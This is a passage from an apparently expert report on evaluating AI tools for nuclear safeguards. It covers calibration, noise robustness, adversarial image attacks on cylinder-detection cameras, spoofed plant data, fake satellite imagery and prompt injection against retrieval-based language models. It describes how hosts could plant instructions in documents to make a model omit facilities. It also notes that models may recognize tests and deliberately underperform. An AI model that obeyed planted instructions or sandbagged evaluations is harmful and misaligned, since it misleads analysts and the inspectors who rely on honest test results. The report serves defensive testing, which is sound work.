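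Gastelum and colleagues anticipate the objection that a drop in performance is to be expected because synthetic pictures come from a different distribution. They accept that this is technically true, but reply that a person who has seen one container can recognize two side by side. If people can answer correctly from the data and models cannot, they argue, the fault lies with the models. The dispute is mainly about what researchers should work on next. Whichever side is right, an inspector deciding whether to rely on a tool needs to know how it performs on real footage.

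The gap between real and synthetic data can be narrowed. *Reducing the Feature Distance between Real and Synthetic Data* (2025) reports better recognition of 48-type cylinders in real images after training on the synthetic images that most resembled real ones, adding camera sensor noise, and dropping images in which the object was very small. This method needs real images for comparison. If testers later score the model on those same images, information from the test set will have leaked into training.

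### Confidence and calibration

A model usually attaches a confidence to its answer, and an inspector with 10,000 flagged items could start with the most confident ones. That only makes sense if the confidence figures are reliable. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) gives the example of ten answers with a confidence of 0.7 each. The model is perfectly calibrated on them if seven are correct. Lane counts 82 major ways to measure calibration.

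The most common is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring the sign, and then they average the differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

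Suppose the camera tool gives 60 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 48 (80 per cent) are correct, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 24 (60 per cent) are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A model can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes a model that always answers "cat" with an average confidence of 0.7. If 70 per cent of the pictures show cats, its calibration error is zero. In the same way, a camera tool that gave every frame a probability of one in 100,000 would be perfectly calibrated for the enrichment plant but would not help the inspector. Calibration error is also an average, and *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out that it cannot detect differences in calibration between subsets of the data. A tool could be too confident at night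 and too cautious by day and still look well calibrated overall.

Anderson and colleagues show that methods of estimating a model's uncertainty can differ substantially even when their calibration errors are almost the same. They used NukeLM, a language model that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had trained to sort scientific abstracts into 60 disciplines, which could help analysts follow another country's research. The researchers tuned three methods until their calibration errors were between 0.129 and 0.132. Accuracy was also similar, between 67.3 and 68.7 per cent. But coverage, which is how often the set of disciplines a method considered credible included the right one, was 70.4 per cent for the first method, 79.5 per cent for the second and 83.3 per cent for the third.

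With the first method, the set would therefore omit the right discipline in about 30 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for the third. No single one of these figures would be enough to choose a method. The third method took almost 217 minutes to run, compared with less than two for the second, and a method can raise its coverage just by naming more disciplines each time.

### Noise and plausible explanations

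Test images are often cleaner than the data a tool processes in use, so testers add noise and measure how quickly accuracy falls. Anderson and colleagues report such a test on spectrograms, which are images of how the frequencies in a signal change over time. Oak Ridge National Laboratory compared a standard image model with a version that had random noise added to its internal calculations to make it more robust.

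| Noise level | Standard model, % correct | More robust model, % correct | Difference in signals, if the test used 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.4 | 87.5 | +1 |
| 0.10 | 71.9 | 75.0 | +1 |
| 0.15 | 56.3 | 62.5 | +2 |
| 0.20 | 56.3 | 53.1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 25.0 | 40.6 | +5 |
| 0.50 | 12.5 | 21.9 | +3 |
| 0.75 | 3.1 | 9.4 | +2 |
| 1.00 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |

The paper gives the second noise level as 0.01, presumably a misprint for 0.10. The more robust model did better at six of the eight levels, equally well at one, and worse at 0.20. Every percentage is a rounded multiple of 1/32, which suggests that the test used only 32 signals. If so, the more robust model got one fewer signal right at 0.20, and its largest advantage, at 0.25, was five signals. The results favour the more robust model overall, but a larger test is needed to support the paper's claim that the method "can greatly enhance"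 robustness. Both models were wrong most of the time at noise levels of 0.25 and above, so in practice the amount of noise in the real signals matters more than the inspector's choice of model.

The same researchers also tested whether the model was right for the right reasons. They used software that marks the parts of a picture that most influenced an answer. Experts expected these marks to form vertical stripes on the spectrograms, along the frequency axis, and the researchers judged the models against that expectation. A model trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, sometimes produced the expected stripes too, but in those cases it had classified the spectrogram as "curtains". An explanation that matches expert opinion is therefore weak evidence unless someone also checks the model's answer.

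### Language models on open sources

Analysts who search news and scientific papers for signs of undeclared activity can use language models to summarize and sort what they find. A camera tool either flags a frame or does not, but a language model's output can also include a made-up shipment or date. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, from Idaho National Laboratory, lists such fabrications among the known deficiencies that limit these models in nuclear work. Another is that the same question can get a different answer each time. Testers should therefore ask each question more than once, but they cannot count the repeats as independent cases under the rule of three.

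A test should also record how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer. Suppose two models each fail to answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first gives a wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases and the second in 5 per cent, the first gives 24 false answers and the second gives two. Even with the second model, an analyst would have to check any statement that could end up in a finding. This rate does not measure how many questions a model can answer correctly, so a model that declined every question would have a perfect score.

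The IAEA's analysts mostly need answers from documents they have in front of them, so a test for them should use real documents and include questions the documents do not answer. The mix of questions also matters. *HIP-LLM* (2025) proposes estimating a language model's reliability for a particular pattern of use. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time on news reports and 70 per cent on technical papers, its overall reliability is 92.5 per cent for an analyst who reads nine news reports for every technical paper, and 82.5 per cent for one who reads equal numbers of each.

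Some recent models also generate text during a test stating that they are being tested. If a new model misbehaves less often in tests than its predecessor but generates such text more often, it is hard to tell how much better it would behave outside a test.

Sample-size calculations can mislead when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. If a model recognizes a test and behaves the same way throughout, its answers are not independent, and thousands of extra questions reveal little about how it behaves at other times. Testers can make recognition harder by using real documents and slipping unmarked test questions into analysts' daily work. A simple image classifier, such as the camera tool, cannot reason about whether it is being tested.

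### Monitoring after deployment

A test result describes the conditions at the time of the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. At the enrichment plant, a new lamp or a repainted floor could cause it. A random held-out sample hides the problem because it puts old and new data in both the training and test sets. In 14 of Roth's datasets with genuine dates, ignoring time inflated the AUC by 0.023 on average. Developers can reduce this error by training on older footage and testing on the most recent.

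Once a tool is in service, Anderson and colleagues suggest monitoring the distribution of its confidence scores and continually rechecking its calibration. A change in either may mean the tool needs retraining or recalibration. If the model runs on a supplier's computers and the user sees only its answers, the user has to test it through those answers. Asking a fixed set of questions with known answers every week would also show whether the supplier had changed the model.

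The camera tool raises about 190 false alarms in a normal week. If a new lamp pushed that to 600, or cut it to 50, the inspector would notice. Calibration is harder to recheck because someone has to establish the right answers. Inspectors do that for the frames they look at, nearly all of them flagged, so they soon learn if false alarms increase but learn almost nothing about misses, which barely change the number of flags.

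### Cases that an adversary picks

All of these tests average over cases that arose by chance or that a developer thought of. Suppose that in a large, careful test, the camera tool misses every cylinder that is more than half hidden behind something else and catches all the others. If the hidden cylinders make up 1 per cent of the test, the tool catches 99 per cent overall. That figure would be a fair forecast for a plant where the host isn't hiding cylinders, but a host could make the tool miss a cylinder every time by parking a trolley so that it covers more than half of the cylinder.

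More test pictures of the same kind would only make the 99 per cent figure more precise. Limbo is public, and so are the findings that models overlook cylinders at the back of a row and depend on backgrounds. A host could use both to do its own research and decide what to try first.

Kaur's calculations suggest that testers would make better use of their time by trying to defeat a tool than by running more ordinary tests. Suppose a team would succeed against 90 per cent of weak tools but only 10 per cent of strong ones. If the team fails, the odds that the tool is strong rise ninefold. At a fault rate of 0.1 per cent, an ordinary test would need about 4,400 clean cases to shift the odds as much. The team's success rates are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured such rates for safeguards tools. Sandia has made a start with an experiment in deceiving models on Limbo's images.

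The attackers must be skilled enough to defeat weak tools, but if they defeat every tool, their success alone can't separate good tools from bad ones. This happened with Johnston's assessors, who defeated every seal they studied. The time and skill each attack required were more informative, and a test of the camera tool should record them too.

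## Experiments in deceiving image classifiers

In a deception experiment, testers try to make the model fail by changing the pictures or the objects in them, as a host might. A model can do very well in a reliability test and completely fail a deception experiment, because the two measure different things.

### Average cases and worst cases

A model's risk is its average loss. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, the ordinary risk is just the error rate:

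ordinary risk = average over inputs x of loss(x)

For adversarial risk, an adversary first changes each input in the most damaging way it can. The change, δ, has to come from an allowed set, such as all changes too small for a person to notice:

adversarial risk = average over inputs x of the largest loss(x + δ) for any allowed δ

Adversarial risk is the share of inputs that the model already gets wrong or that an adversary can turn into errors. A figure for this risk means little without a description of the changes the adversary is allowed to make.

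Suppose the camera tool scores each frame and flags those that score 0.50 or above. Of 1,000 frames that show a cylinder, 990 have scores spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.60, and ten score below 0.50. The tool catches 99 per cent of them, so its ordinary risk is 1 per cent. A host that can lower any score by slightly more than 0.10 can push all 990 below the threshold, so the adversarial risk is 100 per cent. If the host can lower scores by only 0.05, about half of the 990 drop below the threshold and the adversarial risk is about 50 per cent.

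Small changes can have such large effects because a picture has so many pixels. Limbo's synthetic images are 720 pixels square, or 518,400 pixels. If a model's score is a simple weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative, random noise raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, and most of the effect cancels out. The remaining effect is typically proportional to the square root of the number of pixels, which is 720. An attacker who knows the weights can make every pixel move the score in the same direction, so the effect is proportional to 518,400, which is 720 times as large for the same change per pixel. Real neural networks are more complicated, but this is roughly why a model can tolerate noise and still be easy to deceive.

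### Sandia's altered cylinders

In 2021, Sandia National Laboratories planned to include adversarial examples, which are images altered to deceive a model, in its Limbo dataset. In *Deep Deception*, Farley and Katinas (2023) altered a subset of Limbo's images and tested a highly accurate model on them. They used a method that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017, which searches for the smallest change that makes a model give a wrong answer. The model misclassified every altered image, although the changes were invisible to the human eye. The attack also succeeded on images with more than one target object.

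Even with only 30 independent images, deceiving the classifier every time would imply a true success rate above about 90 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The result applies to one model and one set of pictures, though, and deceiving a different model might require larger changes to the images.

In an earlier talk with the same title, Farley, Gastelum and Shead (2022) applied the method to pictures of the large curved cooling towers found at many power stations. A nearly imperceptible change made a model label a cooling tower as something else, and another made it detect a cooling tower where there was none. An attacker could therefore use the method to cause missed detections or false alarms.

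Farley and Katinas also demonstrated a countermeasure that uses a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into wave patterns, from broad to very fine. Broad patterns dominate in ordinary photographs, while tiny pixel changes tend to add faint, fine ones, so an altered image can stand out in the transform even if it looks normal. Running this check on the camera tool's frames would take little computing power. If it raised a false alarm on one frame in a thousand, the inspector would have to look at 1,000 extra frames a year, which would take about half an hour. The inspector would still be able to see the cylinder in an altered frame.

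Limbo's users can download a collection of adversarial images made with the Carlini and Wagner method, along with the model that misclassifies them. Developers can use the collection to try out a detector, but it is much less useful for measuring adversarial risk because the images were not made to fool the developers' own model.

### What the attacker would need

In the talk *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Sandia researcher Kegelmeyer (2023) calls most early work on evasion unrealistic because it assumed an attacker who knew every internal value of the model and could change any pixel by any amount. Farley and Katinas likewise altered pixels directly, which a host could do only after the camera had taken the picture.

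The host would first need to know something about the model. In *Evasion Attacks*, another Sandia briefing, Farrell (2023) calls access "white-box" if the attacker can see the model's training data, structure and internal values, "grey-box" if the attacker can see some of these, and "black-box" if the attacker can observe only its inputs and outputs. A host at the enrichment plant might not even have black-box access, since it does not normally learn which frames the tool flags. But an inspector's question about a particular frame would reveal something about what the tool flags, and some state authorities help to develop the IAEA's review software.

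Keeping a classifier secret protects it only partly, because examples that deceive one network tend to deceive others, as *SafetyNet* (2017) noted. A host could train its own model on public images of cylinders and practise deceiving it. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reviews research on this approach for overhead images.

The host would also have to gain access to the image on its way from the camera to the tool. Kegelmeyer gives a medical example he considers realistic, in which attackers intercept lung scans inside a hospital's computer system and add false signs of cancer. *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams* describes a similar threat to safeguards data on their way to the IAEA.

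Digital signatures are the main defence. The camera computes a signature for each picture using a secret key that the host does not have, and, like a hash, the signature no longer matches if anyone changes the picture. A host would have to steal the key, alter the picture inside the camera before it is signed, or reach the inspector's computer after the signature check. Any of these would be a serious breach, and a host that managed one would have better options than an invisible change. It could, for example, substitute old footage, which would deceive a person as well as the tool.

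Signing footage therefore makes Sandia's attack much less likely at the plant. But satellite images pass from the satellite operator to the IAEA, perhaps through other companies, and each transfer needs protection.

### Patterns on real objects

A host that cannot touch the image files can still change what the camera sees. Such physical attacks are harder because the effect has to survive changes in distance, angle and light. In an early experiment, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*) viewed altered images through a phone camera and found that a large fraction still deceived the classifier.

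For overhead imagery, two field experiments had very different results. In the first, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, trained a model to detect cars from above. They printed patterns designed to lower its scores and put them on the roofs of three cars or on the ground around them. They then filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The average score fell by between 25 and 80 per cent, depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern. (The paper's text gives 85 per cent as the maximum, but its detailed results stop at 80.)

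A detector can still find a car after its score drops. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the detector finds it after a 25 per cent drop but misses it after an 80 per cent drop. The researchers also did not test printed random patterns in the field for comparison. Random patterns that they inserted digitally lowered scores by 22 to 51 per cent, so part of the effect on the real cars may have come from covering the roof with any pattern.

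In the second experiment, reported in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fixed printed patterns to a Jeep and drove it around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it, mostly from about 120 metres. They found no frame of the film in which a printed pattern worked. The patterns had worked well in digital tests, where one cut a detector's average precision, a combined measure of misses and false detections, from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.71.

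They suspected that the main problem was scale. Close-up phone pictures of the printed patterns still confused the detectors, but in a digital example, shrinking either the pattern or the picture to 89.5 per cent of its size removed the effect. They concluded that the real-world threat may be overstated. They acknowledged that they had limited resources, did not explore the possibilities systematically and judged some results by eye.

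Preparation probably explains much of the difference. Du and colleagues had complete knowledge of their detector and designed the patterns using hundreds of pictures of the same street and car park where they later filmed. They also allowed for variations in size, angle and brightness. Hartnett and colleagues designed theirs using existing collections of overhead images and varied the size for only one pattern.

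A host is in most respects better placed than either team to deceive the classifier, though it may know less about the model. At the enrichment plant, the camera doesn't move, and the host controls the lamps and can photograph the hall for years. For indoor cameras, I would therefore give more weight to the first experiment, even though both teams worked outdoors.

Deceiving a classifier is much harder for the host when the images come from a satellite. One satellite collection that Hartnett and colleagues used has a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, at which the roof pattern from the car experiment would cover only about four pixels by three. The smaller patterns in the desert test were 160 pixels wide, so an equally detailed pattern would have to be 48 metres wide on the ground, and an analyst who looked at the image would probably notice it.

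Digital tests can also rank attacks in the wrong order. In Du and colleagues' digital test of the street scene, patterns around the car lowered scores by 81 per cent and patterns on the roof by 71 per cent, but on the real cars the roof patterns worked better. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found the same digital order in new tests and argue that digital experiments alone are not enough. But they reuse the physical results from 2021, so the evidence for the reversal still comes from a single field experiment, in which only two cars had both kinds of pattern. Researchers still test physical attacks mostly on digital images, according to *ColorFD* (2026), and the lack of field tests is worse for overhead imagery.

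A host may not need calculated patterns to deceive a classifier. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied ways of hiding objects from military AI. They found many of these attacks impractical because an attacker would need too much knowledge and access, and they pointed to proven methods of deception that do not involve AI. At the enrichment plant, a tarpaulin might hide a cylinder from both the tool and the inspector. Testers should try covers and decoys as well as printed patterns.

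Testers should count missed movements as well as missed frames. If a moving cylinder appears in five frames and a pattern deceives the tool in 80 per cent of frames, the chance that the tool misses all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, provided the misses are independent. They may not be, since the same pattern under the same lamp could deceive the tool in every frame, and the chance would then be closer to 80 per cent.

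### Attackers who know about the defence

Sandia's frequency check can detect changes made by an attacker who is not trying to evade it. A host that knew about the check would look for a change that makes the tool miss the cylinder and also looks normal in the transform. Testers can use an adaptive attack, designed against both the model and its defence, to find out how often this is possible.

Detectors of altered images have often looked less reliable after being tested against new attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a detector that uses a filter designed to find hidden messages in pictures. It reliably detected altered images of handwritten digits made with one leading method. But a year earlier, *SafetyNet* had reported that another detector was easy to deceive with methods not used in its training. Farrell warns that attackers can evade defences very quickly, and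 cites a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods.

An experiment on signals suggests how an attacker might try to get past a frequency check. DeSmet, Girard and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, built their attack mainly from frequencies already present in the data, so filtering did not remove it. It worked on speech recognition and on the stray emissions of electronic equipment. Testers should try the same idea against Sandia's check on images, though this result does not prove that the check would fail. The result also matters for seismic and process data, which are time series.

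*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks got past many defences against printed patterns, but that one called PAD remained robust. It attributes this partly to PAD's complex model, which makes the attacker's calculations difficult. A better method of calculation might therefore succeed against PAD. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that many earlier defences that relied on obstructing such calculations soon failed.

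*Dashed Line Defense* also got past leading defences that disguise a model's scores to mislead an attacker who can only query it. In October 2026, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* tested a new defence of this kind against two adaptive attacks and judged it by whichever did more damage. The new defence did better than two rivals. Judging a defence by the worse result is good practice, but a third attack might do more damage than either.

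The same problem affects the language models that analysts could use to read open sources, since a host can put hidden instructions on its own web pages. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks had success rates above 90 per cent against most of the language-model defences it tested, although the original papers had reported rates near zero. But in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's adaptive attacks did worse than fixed ones in eight of 24 cases and at least as well in the other 16. Testers should run both kinds of attack and report the results of the stronger.

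### Guarantees for small changes

Even a good adaptive test shows only that particular attackers failed. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit will alter a model's answer for a given image, whatever the attacker knows. In the earlier example, if no allowed change could lower a score by more than 0.03, every frame that scored at least 0.53 would stay flagged, or about 693 of the 1,000 frames.

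For real networks, the guarantees usually cover very small changes. Researchers who work with photographs often use a limit of 0.5, with each colour value running from 0 to 1 and the size of a change measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those values. Many image models shrink a picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 colour values. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over all of them alters each value by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Repainting 1,000 pixels, or 2 per cent of the picture, so that every colour value in them shifted by half its range would be a change of about 27, which is 55 times the limit.

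A guarantee of this kind could cover invisible changes like those in Sandia's experiment, if they were small enough, but not a repainted cylinder. Other guarantees cover any pattern within an area of limited size, but not a larger pattern or a change in the lighting of the whole hall. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* likewise notes that certified defences rule out adaptive attacks only within the threat model they assume.

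A guaranteed answer can also be wrong, since the proof shows only that the answer will not change. Testers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and guaranteed. In use, the inspector could review every frame whose answer is not guaranteed. If 90 per cent of the million frames had guaranteed answers, reviewing the other 100,000 at two seconds each would take about 56 hours.

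### What a test report should state

Kegelmeyer recommends that any work on deceiving models describe the adversary's goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy, and that a project spend 1 per cent of its initial budget on writing this down. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, describes its attackers precisely. They could query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and see its responses, but could not alter individual pixels or take over the browser. Where a defence could raise an alarm, an attack counted as successful only if the harmful action came before the first alarm.

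A report on the camera tool should state:

- what the attackers knew about the model, and whether they had a copy of it or only a similar one
- whether they could alter image files, or only objects and lighting in the hall
- how many people took part, for how long, and how many attempts they made
- how many cylinder movements they hid out of all those they tried to hide, and how many the tool missed when nobody was trying to deceive it
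- whether they knew about the defences and could practise against them.

The last item can change the result greatly. Suppose a team hides 3 of 60 staged movements when it does not know about the frequency check, and 24 of 60 after a month of practice against it. The IAEA should plan on the second figure, 40 per cent, because a host has plenty of time to learn about the defences of equipment that stays in its building for years.

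## Experiments with falsified facility data, imagery and text

An AI tool can work as designed and still mislead an inspector if someone falsifies the evidence before it reaches the tool. The Stuxnet malware deceived operators this way at an Iranian enrichment plant. It imitated normal sensor readings while periodically changing the speed of the centrifuge motors, and damaged 984 machines. Stuxnet's makers first had to get into the plant's control system, whereas a host that wants to deceive inspectors already owns the instruments.

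### Readings from the host's own instruments

Plant operators record large amounts of data for process control, safety, security and accounting. Inspectors would like to use these data too. Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022) explain in *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing* that inspectors do so only to a limited extent, partly because it is hard to be sure that nobody has tampered with the readings. The IAEA can install its own equipment, but the need to authenticate the data makes many such systems extremely expensive.

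One way to search process data uses a model trained on past readings to predict, for example, how much enriched uranium a plant should produce from a given input. Software subtracts the prediction from the actual reading, and a second algorithm decides whether the difference is normal. A host can defeat this method by changing the reading to match the prediction, or it can interfere with the prediction itself. *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams* describes how altered sensor data could make a facility model's predictions differ from the plant's real operation, which would help a state mask a diversion. The paper offers a testbed for exploring such threats.

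Grimes and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used example data from a nuclear facility to develop an algorithm that detects activities of interest. They then used machine learning to estimate how hard it would be to conceal those activities by spoofing, assuming that inspectors could trust some of the operator's instruments. If a few trusted instruments make spoofing hard enough, the IAEA could use data from the others without paying to secure every instrument.

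Suppose a host must falsify 6 of 20 instruments to hide a diversion, and the IAEA has secretly authenticated 5 of the 20, chosen at random. The chance that the host avoids all five is 2,002 ÷ 15,504, or about 13 per cent. In practice the host would probably know which instruments the IAEA had authenticated and would not falsify them. The authenticated readings would then help only if they were physically linked to the false ones, as the weight of a cylinder is linked to the flow of gas into it.

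*AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) tested four methods of detecting falsified data from METL, a liquid-sodium test loop at Argonne National Laboratory, using 214 of the loop's 11,899 data points. The best method, which looks for sudden changes in how the data behave, had a mean AUC of 0.785, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The other three scored between 0.58 and 0.64. Coordinated attacks on several parts of the loop were the easiest kind to detect, with an AUC of 0.739, perhaps because each extra false reading is another chance for a contradiction. The hardest kind had an AUC of 0.592. An inspector could use methods with this accuracy to decide what to look at first, but not to rule out spoofing.

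A host can also hide a diversion within measurement error by taking small amounts over time. Suppose it takes 5 kilograms of uranium a month and falsifies its own readings to cover the loss, while the inspector's trusted instruments can check the monthly balance with a standard error of 10 kilograms. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, each monthly check has about a 13 per cent chance of detecting the loss. If the monthly errors are independent, a single check on the whole year's balance, at the same false-alarm rate, has about a 53 per cent chance of detecting the missing 60 kilograms.

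Checking whether a facility's readings obey physical laws, such as conservation of mass and energy, can reveal false data without examples of past attacks. Sandia explored this approach for reactors in *Development of Defenses against False Data* (2018). A host could still evade the check by falsifying a complete set of readings that obeyed the same laws, but that is much more work than changing one number.

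### A diverter and a classifier trained against each other

A host that cannot falsify a reading may still be able to run its plant so that the true reading looks normal. Antineutrinos are a good test of this. Every fission reactor emits these particles, and they pass through any shielding, so a detector outside the reactor can pick up a few. Their number and energies depend on the reactor's power and the mix of uranium and plutonium in its core.

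Dunbrack (2024), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Antineutrino-Based Nuclear Reactor Safeguards*, set two learning programs against each other in a simulation of a small fast reactor. The first simulated a diverter who removed fuel containing plutonium and replaced it with uranium. It chose how many fuel assemblies to take, from which ring of the core, how highly to enrich the replacement uranium, and at what power to run the reactor. A classifier had to distinguish the altered core from the declared one from their antineutrino emissions. The second program adjusted how fast the classifier learned.

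After each round, the simulation compared the classifier's detection probability with a target. Dunbrack based such targets on the IAEA's figures of 20, 50 and 90 per cent for low, medium and high risk, and suggested higher ones for diversions that a state could carry out with little technology. The diverter made its first 100 choices at random. In those rounds, the detection probability never exceeded the target when the reactor ran at around 102 per cent of full power, so a small change in power was enough to mask a diversion. The diverter then almost always chose the same ring and enrichment level, and switched between two power levels and two numbers of assemblies.

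The classifiers became only "semi-robust" to the simulated diversions and performed worse than statistical classifiers. This may be partly because the diverter's narrow choices gave the classifier little practice with anything else. The second program also had little influence on the diverter's results. Dunbrack still saw room for improvement, based on the performance of models trained for particular diversions.

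One of the statistical methods in Dunbrack's software is a chi-square test:

χ² = (x − y)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − y)

Here x lists the antineutrino counts at each energy, y lists the counts expected from the declared reactor, and C describes the uncertainty in the expected counts and how the errors are related. A large χ² means the measurement does not fit the declaration. The test requires an accurate model of the declared reactor but no examples of cheating, which helps an inspector who cannot list everything a host might try. Another method, the likelihood ratio, compares how well the measurement fits the declaration with how well it fits one particular diversion, so the inspector has to guess the diversion first.

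A real host would have more options than the simulated one. In a separate test of the software, Dunbrack found that slightly changing a neighbouring reactor's power could delay detection of a discrepancy, but changing it too much sped detection up. A Georgia Tech analysis in *Summary of the 16th Applied Antineutrino Physics Workshop 2023* (2024) concluded that antineutrino detectors would work best as a complement to other safeguards, whatever the reactor's design.

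### Fabricated satellite images

Software can easily detect computer-generated satellite images if it has trained on images from the same generator. In *TerraDiT* (2026), a very simple neural network had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of between 93 and 99 out of 100 on fakes from one image generator. *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) compared two larger models, which were right 95 and 87 per cent of the time. Both were trained and tested on images from the same two collections, in which most of the fakes came from two older generators.

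The collections also make detectors look more accurate than they are, because many of the fakes are poor. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, found blurring, warped shapes and even website logos in earlier collections. They made 30 better fakes by hand, too few to measure a detector's error rate precisely.

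A much larger test from Oak Ridge National Laboratory followed in November 2026. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) combined real images from six sources with fakes from eight recent generators. They trained five detectors on part of this collection and tested them on images from familiar sources and generators, on fakes from new generators, and on fakes from new generators together with real images from new sources.

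| Detector | Familiar material, % correct | New generators, % correct | New generators and sources, % correct | Fakes from new generators caught, % | Real images from new sources called fake, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99 | 89 | 81 | 79 | 18 |
| DINOv3-sup | 99 | 85 | 82 | 72 | 7 |
| Co-Spy | 95 | 86 | 69 | 83 | 46 |
| SimLBR | 94 | 85 | 79 | 78 | 21 |
| UnivFD | 65 | 63 | 70 | 72 | 32 |

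UnivFD performed poorly throughout. The other detectors missed 17 to 28 per cent of the fakes from new generators. Real images from new sources caused many more false alarms but did not increase the misses, and Co-Spy labelled almost half of these real images as fake. An inspectorate that started buying images from a new satellite company could have the same problem with false alarms.

If three of the 2,800 images that the IAEA buys in a year were fakes from a new generator, AIDE would catch two or three. It would also raise about 56 false alarms if the real images came from familiar sources, or about 500 if they came from new ones. Analysts could probably recheck 56 images, but rechecking 500 would be a heavy burden.

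More training images do not solve the problem on their own. Detectors that Arndt and colleagues trained on an older collection of a million images averaged 63 per cent on the other collections, where guessing would give 50. Training on their own collection, about 2 per cent of the size but more varied, raised the average to 71 per cent. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, also blame limited variety. Their method steers an image generator towards realistic fakes that are hard for the detector to classify, then uses them to improve the detector. A forger with a copy of the detector could use the same idea to defeat it.

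Detectors can do better on unfamiliar fakes, at least with general images. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), also from November, describes a detector that was trained on a single generator and was right 96 and 99.7 per cent of the time on two sets of fakes from other generators. On images collected "in the wild", which have often been processed further, it scored between 95 and 98 per cent, while most rivals scored between 46 and 75. This detector is worth testing on the Oak Ridge images. Even a very good result would not be conclusive for long, though. The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) points out that nobody can guarantee success on all future generators, which may not leave the traces that today's detectors look for.

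A host that wants to hide one new building can take a real image and add trees over the building, rather than invent a whole landscape. Arndt and colleagues tested software that marks the altered part of a picture, and scored it pixel by pixel using F1, which runs from 0 to 1. A model trained on an earlier collection scored 0.95 on that collection but only 0.27 on theirs. Training on their images raised the score on their collection to 0.80. Two kinds of alteration remained especially hard to locate: objects copied from elsewhere in the same picture, such as trees a host might use to cover a building, and pictures that a generator had redrawn completely while changing one area.

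### False documents and planted instructions

A language model that reads open sources can mislead an analyst when a document is false or contains text written to change the model's behavior.

False documents are an old problem for the IAEA. In March 2003 it told the UN Security Council that papers describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Parada and colleagues note that some investigations of undeclared nuclear activities began with information from third parties, which the IAEA assesses before using. They quote Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the agency, on the simplest of these checks: "google searches and common sense". Generative AI makes it easy for a forger to add fake news stories, company websites and research papers that such a search would turn up.

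Several false documents can look like independent confirmation. Suppose an analyst puts the odds that a secret plant exists at 1 to 20, and a report of the plant is four times as likely to appear if the plant exists as if it does not. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, to about 3 to 1 in favour. If all three repeat one story, they multiply the odds by only 4, to 1 to 5. A language model's summary may list three sources without showing that they share an origin. Detecting AI-written text would not solve this, since honest authors also use AI to write and translate, and people can write false reports without it.

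Instructions planted in documents can affect systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, the design that Parada and colleagues discuss. In this design, software searches a library for passages relevant to a question and inserts them into the prompt, the text the model responds to. This lets the analyst see what the answer draws on and can reduce invented statements. But the model receives these passages together with the analyst's request, and it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. A host could publish a paper containing text that leads the model to leave a facility out of its summary or to rank other documents as irrelevant.

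The success rates above 90 per cent in *The Attacker Moves Second* are a poor guide to how often attacks on an analyst's system would succeed. Those attackers could adapt their text to each defence, while a host would not normally see what the IAEA's model had done with its document. The host could, however, practise on public models and make up for a low success rate by publishing more documents. If each planted document had a 10 per cent chance of getting into the prompt and a 50 per cent chance of working once there, the chance that at least one of 50 would succeed would be about 92 per cent, assuming independent outcomes.

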